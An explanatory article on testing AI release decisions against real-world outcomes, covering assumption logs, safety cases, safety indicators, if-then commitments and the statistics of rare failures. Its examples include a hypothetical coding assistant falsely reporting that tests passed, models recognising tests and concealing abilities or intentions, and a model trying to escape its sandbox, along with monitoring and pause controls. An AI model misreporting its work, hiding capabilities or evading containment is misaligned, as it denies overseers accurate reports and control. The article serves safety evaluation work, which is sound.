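# How AI developers can test deployment and safety assumptions against observed outcomes

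## What a decision to release an AI system assumes

A company tests an AI system before releasing it, then learns from real use how reliable those tests were. To test the release decision itself, the company writes down beforehand what must be true for the release to be safe, predicts what the records of use will show if it is true, and later compares the prediction with the records. An assumption is a statement that must be true for the decision to be sound, whether or not anyone wrote it down. An observed outcome is anything that people inside or outside the company measure or report once the system is in real use, such as a customer's complaint or a count of false statements in a month of conversations.

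Safety engineers worked this way before AI developers did. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) proposed that operators of hazardous systems such as chemical plants monitor the assumptions behind their safety measures, to catch any that were wrong from the start or became wrong later. She borrowed part of the method from assumption-based planning, which the research organisation RAND had developed for the US Army.

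### The life of a release

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant called Marlin. A programmer gives Marlin a task in plain English, and Marlin reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and reports back. The company is about to replace the current version with a new one.

Engineers train the second version by adjusting the model's weights (the many numbers that determine its output), first on large amounts of text and code and then on practice tasks. They do not write its abilities in one by one, so they run tests before release to find out what it can do. Testers give Marlin ordinary programming tasks, ask it for malicious software, and put it in situations where cheating would be easy. A grader, which may be a person or another model, labels whether each output shows a given behaviour. The behaviour's prevalence is the share of outputs or conversations that show it.

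The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out what a decision to release one of the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market should involve. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, they release a model only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin on top. The margin allows for the possibility that the model gains abilities after the assessment, that tests missed some of what it can do, or that someone circumvents or switches off its safeguards. Developers also file a report that justifies the release and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "would no longer hold", so the code comes close to requiring a list of assumptions.

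A cautious company releases Marlin in stages. It might give the new version to fifty of its own engineers, two weeks later to two thousand customers who volunteered, and a month after that to all three hundred thousand. The Code gives staged release as an example of a safety measure, with access widening as monitoring results come in. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines the post-deployment period as starting when a system is in at least partial working operation. By that definition, the period has already begun when the fifty engineers are using Marlin, and what they see counts as an observed outcome.

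From then on, the company updates, restricts or withdraws Marlin. A company can also return to an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company opened to limited internal use, paused when it did things the existing tests had not caught, tested again, and restored to limited use under continued monitoring.

### Five kinds of assumption

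Test conditions never perfectly match real use, as OpenAI acknowledges in the same account, so developers also have to rely on assumptions. The decision to release Marlin's second version depends on five kinds of assumptions.

Model assumptions are about how the system itself behaves, especially how often it misbehaves when people use it as expected. For example, the team assumes that in no more than 2 of every 10,000 sessions, Marlin tells a user that the tests passed when it never ran them. The assumption has to be about a rate because the same request can produce different outputs at different times.

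User assumptions are about who will use the system and what they will ask it to do. Marlin's team assumes that users are professional programmers who work on a copy of their project and read each change before accepting it. Then a university gives Marlin to its first-year students, and a bank connects it to live servers. Statisticians call this a distribution shift, which means that either the inputs or the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed since the test. The students' inputs differ from the testers'. The bank's staff may type exactly what the testers typed, but the outcome can differ, because "delete the old files" is harmless on a copy and possibly disastrous on a live server.

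Safeguard assumptions are about what the protections around the model will stop. Marlin has a filter to block commands that would send a customer's passwords to an outside address, and it asks the user for permission before it deletes anything. The team assumes that the filter catches 99 in 100 such commands. It also assumes, perhaps without noticing, that users still read each permission request after approving sixty others the same day.

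Measurement assumptions are assumptions that tests and graders can detect what matters. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out several that developers make when they conclude from tests that a model lacks dangerous abilities. They assume that the testers thought of every relevant way the system could cause harm, that the testers got the model to show its full ability, and that the test tasks are a fair stand-in for the dangerous ones. For example, Marlin's failure to break into a practice server is reassuring only if every route into a real server requires the skill that the practice server tested. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and Rao and colleagues cite it as one reason why tests before release need to be checked against real use.

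Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to halt development where the justification falls short. They also think developers cannot currently justify many of them, especially for systems that might cause harm on their own, without a malicious user, so the rule would restrict development heavily. Someone who rejects the rule can still use the list to identify test results that are weaker evidence than they seem. Observing real use provides only some of the missing evidence. A month of ordinary sessions can reveal that Marlin's grader mislabels things, but it provides little evidence about what a skilled attacker could do with Marlin if no such attacker has tried yet.

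Stability assumptions hold that the system people use is the same one the testers tested. Companies rewrite the standing instructions that precede every conversation, connect new tools and replace the weights, and they may do all of this without renaming the product. A test result applies to a snapshot, which is a fixed, stored copy of the model. If a system keeps updating its weights from experience while people use it (continual learning), it differs from the snapshot after the first update.

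### The assumption log

An assumption log lists the team's assumptions in a form that later events can contradict. The team uses the log to repeat a cycle: state an assumption, forecast what should happen if it holds, observe what does happen, compare the two, and revise the assumption as needed. One entry for Marlin, from the week before release, might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
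| Claim | In ordinary use, Marlin says that tests passed when it did not run them in no more than 2 of every 10,000 sessions. |
| Confidence | 80% |
| Expected observation | In a random sample of 200,000 sessions from the first four weeks of general access, the grader flags 40 or fewer. More than 55 contradicts the claim. The grader's instructions stay as they were before release. |
| Date of review | Six weeks after general access begins, or at once if the company changes Marlin's weights or standing instructions. |
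| Action if contradicted | The head of releases moves users back to the earlier version within two days, and the team tests again before another attempt. |

At a rate of 2 in 10,000, the expected count in a sample of 200,000 is 40. The threshold is 55 because, if the true rate were exactly 2 in 10,000, the count would exceed 55 by chance in only about one in a hundred such samples. A count between 41 and 55 is inconclusive and calls for a larger sample. The same entry could also support one step of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

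Writing the claim takes most of the effort. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) contains a similar form, a thirteen-part declaration that an evaluator completes before opening the final set of test data. Its example starts with the claim that legal capability transfers to practice, which is hard to dispute or check. The example replaces this with the claim that a memo on a termination-clause request in Ontario, produced by one frozen application and put through a fixed review procedure, has a less than 3% probability of a substantive defect. Checking a few hundred memos could show that this claim is wrong.

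The confidence figure is more controversial. Leveson distrusts numerical likelihoods for complex systems. One of her examples is the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787, where a failure expected once in 10,000,000 flight hours happened twice in the first 52,000. She would ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail within the system's lifetime, and monitor it if so. Her objection is strongest when a company uses a tiny probability as a reason to stop looking. The figure has a different use in a log, where every assumption is reviewed whatever its number. Because the Boeing estimate was a number, 52,000 flight hours were enough to show that it was badly wrong, whereas an assurance that the batteries were "very safe" could have gone unchallenged for much longer.

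To observe outcomes, the team needs production data, meaning records of real use rather than test prompts, and it has to decide early what those records will contain. If Marlin's logs keep the conversation but not the commands Marlin ran, nobody can tell in week six whether it ran the tests in week two. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) says that information about failures, and about how much a system was used, may be unrecoverable if nobody collected it from the start. Production data also seldom cover all use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study of forecasting misbehaviour at OpenAI, left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so its misbehaviour rates describe only the remaining traffic.

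Williams and colleagues give a working example of the comparison step. They fix the grader's instructions before release, estimate how common each type of misbehaviour will be, and run the same grader on production data afterwards. They then check whether any important type appeared that was missing from their list, whether the known types became more or less common as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones. A forecast also needs to beat a simple baseline. For Marlin, the obvious baseline is that the new version will misreport tests as often as the old one did. If that assumption proves more accurate than the team's forecast, the testing did not improve the team's prediction of this rate.

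The last two fields exist because people can notice that an assumption has failed and still do nothing. Leveson gives the example of the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where an audit two years before the 1984 gas release found alarms and other safety devices that did not work or were inadequate. The company never made sure that anyone fixed them. When the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept its stored chemical cool, it also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. Writing down a threshold, a date and a named person before release makes that kind of drift harder, though a determined management can still override them. Marlin's review date provides for both kinds of change that Leveson distinguishes: those a company can foresee, for which it prepares a response in advance, and unplanned ones, which it finds only by asking periodically whether the assumptions still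 hold.

Suppose that the grader flags 90 sessions. The forecast has failed, and the team moves back to the earlier version without waiting to find out why. The team cannot tell from the count alone which assumption was wrong, because the forecast depended on several. Marlin may be less honest than the team believed. The grader may be wrong: if it flags one honest session in 4,000, it produces about 50 false alarms in a sample of this size, which would leave 40 real cases, the number the claim allowed. The students may have brought projects whose tests cannot run, a situation that the testers hardly tried. Or an engineer may have rewritten Marlin's instructions in the second week. To check these explanations, people can reread the 90 sessions, compare the mix of requests with the mix in the tests, and run the stored snapshot on the same requests to see whether it does any better. Depending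 on what they find, the team revises its estimate for the model, the grader, its picture of the users or the procedure for updates.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Suppose instead that the grader flags 12 sessions and no customer complains. The lack of complaints does not show that the release was a good decision. In one case from *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), a man of 55 has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of the people who have the operation die from it. His physician goes ahead. The man recovers in one version of the story and dies in the other. The physician knew the same things in both versions, so the decision was equally good in both. Baron and Hershey call it outcome bias when a reader thinks worse of the decision because the man died. They quote Edwards, a writer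 on decision analysis, who wrote that "a decision is therefore a bet". The quality of a decision depends on the stakes and the odds when it is made.

Outcomes carry some information about decisions. Baron and Hershey accept that if a judge has no idea what the decision maker knew, a disaster is a fair reason to suspect that the odds were already bad. They also accept that people can learn the odds from the results of a sequence of similar decisions, as they can learn the proportion of red cards in an unfamiliar deck by drawing from it. A log preserves what the company knew at the time of the decision, so a later reviewer doesn't have to guess it from the outcome. It also keeps forecasts in a common form, so a company with many past releases can grade its forecasts with a scoring rule, a formula that rates a probability forecast once the outcome is known.

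A single release may go well purely by luck. If Marlin had a 5% chance of wiping a customer's database in its first six weeks, 19 in 20 such releases would avoid it, and nobody could tell from that outcome alone whether the company had removed the danger or gambled.

Harm can also happen where nobody is checking for it. For example, Marlin copies a password into a public file in March, and a thief uses it in November. The customer never learns how the thief got the password, so the complaints desk has nothing to record. The grader misses it too, because it checks only for false reports about tests. The company's data is therefore the same as if no harm had occurred.

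Safeguards also make forecasts harder to check, because an effective safeguard makes a correct warning look mistaken. Say the team forecasts that Marlin will try to send out passwords in about 30 sessions a month, so it switches on the filter. A manager who sees only that no passwords got out may decide that the team was too pessimistic and the filter is a waste of money. The team can guard against this by forecasting both the number of attempts and how many the filter will block, in this case nearly all of about 30 a month. If the filter's records then show about 30 blocks, the warning was right and the filter worked. If they show none, either Marlin is safer than the team believed or the filter is missing the attempts, and somebody has to read the sessions to find out which.

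## Writing safety assumptions so that outcomes can contradict them

Unlike an assumption log, a safety case shows how the assumptions fit together and how much of the decision fails if one of them is wrong, because it must lay out the argument from particular claims and evidence to the conclusion that the system is safe enough.

### Breaking down a top claim

In industries such as energy and transport, companies once showed that a product was safe by following design rules. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write that accidents between the 1960s and 1980s discredited this approach, because companies could follow the rules without examining the safety of the whole system. Under the safety case approach that emerged instead, the reviewer presumes a system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

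Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that the developer of a current general-purpose model might write. Its top claim is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The developer argues that the system couldn't cause such an event even if it tried, and supports this by listing the abilities it would need and giving test results for each. The case allows a margin for a year of improvements in prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the system improves beyond that margin, the developer must write a new case.

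Nobody could check the one-in-ten-million figure against outcomes, because even if the true risk were a thousand times higher, the system would almost certainly run for decades without such an event. Claims lower down are easier to contradict. If the developer claims that the system cannot write a working attack on a hospital network, a single such attack that a user gets from it would refute the claim.

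The team behind Marlin, the imaginary coding assistant, might start with the claim that general access to the new version will not lead to serious misuse. They could support it with three narrower claims: few customers ask Marlin for malicious software, the safeguards stop nearly all who do, and the company closes the accounts of the rest before they do much damage. Evidence for these claims would include usage records from the old version, the results of staged attacks, and how long past account closures took.

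A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument. For example, the safeguards might have stopped 495 of 500 staged attacks, all carried out by Marlin's own engineers, who have never tried to make money from stolen passwords. The count would be correct, but it would be weaker evidence about criminals than it first appeared. Another defeater could affect how the three claims combine. An attacker who gets through can publish the method, and thousands of people can copy it before the company closes the first account. The top claim would then be false even if all three claims were accurate about attackers acting separately.

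AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, recommends looking for defeaters (reasons a safety argument may fail) by hiring people to try to break the safeguards and by writing countercases (arguments that the system is unsafe). It adds that the value of a failed search depends on who searched, so a developer who cites a red team's failure to break the safeguards must also argue that the team was skilled and had good reason to try hard.

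Developers sometimes leave out the argument that connects a claim to its evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published example that gives evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence would establish that claim. The explanation would have included assumptions, such as that the test tasks resemble real attacks, and developers are unlikely to monitor assumptions that nobody has written down.

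Having several arguments for safety helps less if the same fact could defeat them all. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by a researcher who worked on that safety case, describes an earlier plan to base it on three largely independent arguments, including that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage and that it did not intend any. The researcher now considers the plan "not that workable". One general difficulty with such plans is that a model that recognises tests could conceal both its abilities and its intentions. A developer who multiplied the separate chances of error would then greatly underestimate the chance that all the arguments were wrong.

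### Turning a claim into an indicator

"The safeguards make misuse unlikely" is compatible with almost any outcome. If somebody uses Marlin to steal passwords, the team can reply that unlikely things sometimes happen. To make the claim testable, they have to specify which misuse and which safeguards they mean, how unlikely the misuse should be, and how they would find out if it happened.

A count of blocked requests doesn't show how many attacks get through. So every week, staff test Marlin by sending it 500 disguised requests for password-stealing programs from ordinary customer accounts. Because they know which requests they sent, they can count how many get through.

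| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Marlin's refusals and its output filter together stop at least 99 in 100 requests for password-stealing programs. |
| Indicator | How many of the 500 planted requests get such a program out of Marlin. |
| Threshold | 12 or more. |
| Interval | Weekly, with fresh wording for a third of the requests. A week with no count is a breach. |
| Owner | The head of misuse prevention, or a named deputy. |
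| Action | Within 24 hours, the owner switches on a stricter filter and stops admitting new customers. Within two weeks, the owner and a reviewer from another team decide whether the claim still holds. |

If exactly 1 in 100 requests got through, the team would expect five a week, and chance alone would produce a week with 12 or more about once in four years. Without the rule about a missing count, a team under pressure might avoid a breach by skipping the measurement.

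This is a safety performance indicator, a measured quantity with a threshold that is tied to one claim in a safety case. Crossing the threshold casts doubt on the claim. The term comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles. An indicator can reveal a false claim before anyone is harmed. In this example, a failure would harm no one because staff planted all 500 requests. A safety case becomes dynamic when the company attaches indicators to its claims and revises the argument as measurements come in.

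Suppose 14 planted requests succeed in the ninth week. The owner switches on the stricter filter before anyone knows the cause. The reviewers then check the count, look for what changed, and identify which other claims relied on this one. They may find that the safeguards now stop only about 97 in 100 requests. That might be tolerable if hardly any customers ask for malicious software, but the team would have to argue this again using the lower figure. Otherwise, the team repairs the safeguards or ends general access.

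The planted requests cover only attacks that the staff can imagine. The team could therefore also start a review after a single confirmed report from an outside security firm that Marlin wrote malware.

OpenAI uses a much faster rule inside the company. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated systems that monitor tool-using models for unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

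Under this rule, the model is paused when there is uncertainty, so it doesn't keep running while staff debate an ambiguous alert. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. The rule also works only when the monitors detect something, so OpenAI would need to plant violations, as Marlin's team plants requests, to find out how much the monitors miss.

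### Commitments made in advance

The last row of Marlin's table is an if-then commitment, meaning that the company does Y if it observes X. Large AI developers have made similar commitments for whole families of models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that three developers' policies all set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Such commitments let developers prepare for the decision before they have a finished model to sell, and let outsiders check later whether the developers kept their word.

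OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if it could open unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development.

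The "if" and the "then" both leave room for judgement. Two honest people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a way of causing harm is unprecedented, or whether safeguards sufficiently minimise it. A more exact threshold isn't necessarily better. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objected that the first version of Anthropic's policy set specific numerical thresholds without rigorous justification and described its safety levels in an open-ended way. She also argued that such policies need a way to hold developers accountable when they wrongly classify a dangerous model as safe.

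In a company-wide policy, a developer sets out what it will do at each threshold, but it may never explain why a model just below a threshold is safe enough to release. The developer could therefore keep every commitment and still release a dangerous model. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases could help, because the developer would have to defend the assumption that a particular model below the threshold is safe enough.

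Developers also rewrite their policies, sometimes just as the policies begin to restrict them. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it. A company might do this because it has learned that a threshold was badly drawn, or to avoid the consequences of crossing it. METR found that developers expected to update their policies as they understood the risks better, whereas OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* promises updates as the company's processes and regulatory requirements change. New regulation may be a good reason to rewrite a policy, but it isn't evidence that a model is safer than the company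 thought.

Marlin's ninth week shows how to distinguish a revision based on evidence from moving the threshold. After the 14 successes, an engineer points out that six of the password-stealing programs contain errors and would never run. She proposes counting only working programs, which reduces the total to eight, below the threshold. Her proposal may well be reasonable, because a broken program steals nothing, but the same rule should then apply to the earlier weeks. If about five programs a week got through before and two of them worked, eight is four times the usual number, so the safeguards have still got worse.

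The reviewers should also ask whether the engineer would have proposed her rule after a good week, and whether the team knew about the broken programs when it set the threshold. If the team knew and counted them anyway, the programs aren't new evidence. Publishing the old count beside the new one for a few months would let other people judge the change. The prescribed action should go ahead while the argument continues, because otherwise anyone could avoid it by starting an argument.

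By these standards, OpenAI's actions in August 2026 look more like tightening than evasion. The Free Press Journal reports that the company strengthened its monitoring, applied tougher safeguards when scaling up training, and kept many Astra-related workloads on hold until they met a higher security standard. The timing is still awkward. Unless OpenAI also reports how its models measure against the old thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether the new framework permits something the old one would have stopped.

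### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A safety case written just before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes during training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers adjust it to favour whatever scored well.) OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

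The documentation covers training the model to behave as intended, confining it, and monitoring it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the journalist 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI wants staff to challenge this documentation. After the training team writes its case, another employee writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

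Under the guidelines, OpenAI also wants the company to activate a plan for pausing all affected runs if somebody discovers a problem that may invalidate a case, such as a new security flaw. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* adds that developers should set thresholds that block a run and track whether models recognise tests. These are if-then commitments in form, but a blocking threshold isn't binding until someone chooses its value.

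In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks the list would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried it all out, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. thezvi worries that developers can only list the risks they have thought of, and that the vetoes belong to senior managers when board members and technical staff should hold some too.

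The same post argues that OpenAI should treat an attempt as a misalignment incident even if the safeguards stop it or the model abandons it. Suppose a model tries to leave its sandbox, the closed environment where it runs, and fails. The failure supports the claim that the sandbox works, but the attempt contradicts the claim that the model doesn't try to escape. A company that counts only successful escapes wouldn't learn that the claim about the model was false until the sandbox failed too.

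The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use by OpenAI's own staff or the public, as The Indian Express notes. In November, OpenAI described a broader process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before public release. It accepts that these requirements slow its releases. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on that post, describes a central control that can stop further model output in research within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built the control into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team never set up a way to shut down its own project.

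OpenAI has also proposed that developers agree on shared thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the proposal doesn't yet specify the exact threshold or how a company would pass the first check. Until the companies settle both, nobody could use observed outcomes to show that a company had broken the agreement.

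### Objections to safety cases

A person who has to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for reasons to think otherwise. Feakins and colleagues discuss a version of this objection from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that he is describing safety cases done badly. In established safety engineering, the people who write a safety case collect evidence about risks throughout a system's development and build the argument from it.

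That reply describes how engineers ought to work, but a company racing to release a model may work differently. Dissent reports and thresholds that the team sets in advance help, but authors who want a release can still choose indicators that are unlikely to cross those thresholds. Marlin's team could plant 500 clumsy requests a week and report excellent results for years. Letting the author of the dissent report choose some of the indicators would make it harder to rely on easy tests like these.

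A more general criticism is that a long, orderly document gives false assurance. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", a term Feakins and colleagues use for documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics, including Leveson, who argue that an adequate safety case is very difficult to write and to review. They also report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Practitioners' approval is weak evidence because their profession uses the method, and a plant that never had an accident might have been just as safe without a safety case.

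Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI researchers for borrowing the term "safety case" while neglecting much of the engineering behind it. They compare AI with aircraft, which are safe to fly mainly because of decisions engineers make throughout the design. Testing whether a propeller survives a bird strike and completing test flights without a crash are only part of the case. Many AI safety cases, by contrast, rest on a developer testing a finished model and finding nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case before training and keep a hazard log, which records each source of harm and what staff are doing about it. A named risk owner would decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Their example traces two dangers, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, through development, deployment and the period afterwards.

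These practices would make it easier to learn from outcomes. If a deployed model gives dangerous chemical advice, a developer with a hazard log can find out what staff did about that danger during training and who judged the remaining risk acceptable. But the example is only an illustration, and Feakins and colleagues do not test whether a case built this way would expose a false assumption sooner.

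Feakins and colleagues also concede that some of the traditional mathematics may not transfer to systems as unpredictable as AI models. Engineers usually assess a risk by combining its probability with its severity, but if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite. They turn to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a risk owner stop adding protections when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This doesn't fully resolve the problem, because no cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss. Somebody still has to decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, and they can't derive the answer from the developer's production data.

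AISI wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, because doing so would mean assuming the results of experiments no one had run. It recommended writing detailed partial cases so that other people could look for flaws in them. Anthropic likewise presented its early drafts as sketches, and said that a safety case should ideally set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A partial case can show which experiments the developer needs to run before releasing a much more advanced model, but it cannot justify the release.

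## How much a record of outcomes can show

Suppose Marlin works through 1,000 sessions without deleting a file that it should have kept. It may never make that mistake, but if it made it once in every 5,000 sessions on average, it would still have about an 82% chance of a clean record. A clean record rules out a failure rate only if a failure would very probably have happened by now at that rate.

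### Records with no failures

Say that each session has the same chance p of a failure, and that sessions are independent, so a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that n sessions are all clean is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

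p ≈ 3/n

The last line follows because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The result, called the rule of three, is that 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out a death rate above about 1 in 100, but not one of 1 in 200.

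The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If Marlin's true rate were exactly 3/n, one team in twenty would still see a clean record and wrongly conclude that the rate was lower. The 95% isn't the probability that the rate is below 3/n, which also depends on what the team had reason to believe beforehand.

To rule out a behaviour with a rate of 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000, a developer needs about 100,000 turns in which it never appears, where a turn is one reply from the model. Williams and colleagues needed about 700,000 turns for almost the same rate, 0.00286%. They were looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed, and they assumed that their audit would be sure to notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They also wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds, which left 0.5% for each. In 700,000 turns, a behaviour at that rate appears about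 20 times on average and has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

Rarer failures are much harder to find. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a test of one million is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. The developer would need to test 30 million conversations to raise that chance to 95%. But a service that handles 100 million conversations a month would produce about ten of these failures in that time.

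Real sessions are also seldom independent. If a customer's script sends Marlin the same request every night, 1,000 clean nights provide little more evidence than the first few did. Suppose 100,000 clean sessions consist of 5,000 different tasks, each repeated twenty times with nearly identical results. The team then has closer to 5,000 independent trials, so its upper bound is about 60 per 100,000 instead of 3.

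### Cars, aircraft and extreme reliability

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars, whose failures are far more dangerous. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

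That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for cars that do have failures, and for injuries and crashes, which are more common than deaths:

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
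| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than human drivers' rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives the company an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the company would need to drive 215 billion miles to detect the difference in deaths.

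The second row is so much larger than the first because the precision of an estimate depends on how many failures the company has counted. A count of x independent failures typically varies by about √x through chance alone. To bring the 95% margin of error down to 20% of the estimate, the company needs (1.96/0.2)² failures, or about 96, however rare they are. Rarer failures take more turns to collect, and an AI system that misbehaves in 3 of every 100,000 turns would need about 3.2 million turns to produce 96.

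More than twenty years earlier, Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar conclusion about computers in aircraft and other critical systems in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They considered an observer who starts with no information about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To have a 50% chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

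Fixing failures as they appear improves a program, but with diminishing returns. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total running time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose only from 289 to 1,054. Common faults show up first, so engineers remove them early and then wait longer to find faults that matter less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so some of the evidence from before the repair no longer counts.

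A developer's past successes could give an observer more confidence at the start. Suppose the company behind Marlin has made ten releases by the same method, and all ten met its safety requirement. If the company knew nothing about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini would put the chance that the next release also meets the requirement at (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past successes. Here that is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. They think even this is probably too optimistic, because it assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

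In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list criticises Kalra and Paddock for considering only how far a car has driven without an accident. Nobody would build a self-driving car without precautions that justify some confidence in it before it drives. The criticism is fair and applies to AI models too, but it doesn't make claims of extreme reliability much easier to support. The contributor concedes that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to expect a million failure-free hours after testing for 1,000 hours essentially has to expect them before testing starts.

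Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with fixed limits on what testing could show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the pair denied having set any. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford. By then, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but a simulated environment may be unrealistic, and the program that marks the results may be unreliable. An AI developer who generates ten million test conversations overnight has the same two problems.

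### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Suppose Marlin falsely reports passing its tests in 10 of every 100,000 sessions. The grader flags 80% of the sessions that contain a false report (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99.99% of the sessions that don't (its specificity). In 100,000 sessions, it flags 8 of the 10 real cases and about 10 of the other 99,990. The team sees about 18 flags, nearly twice the actual number of false reports, and most of the flags are wrong.

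If the team knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards. The grader's false positive rate is 1 minus its specificity, so:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Here the false positive rate is 10 per 100,000, so the corrected rate is (18 − 10)/(0.8 − 0.0001), or 10 per 100,000. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models.

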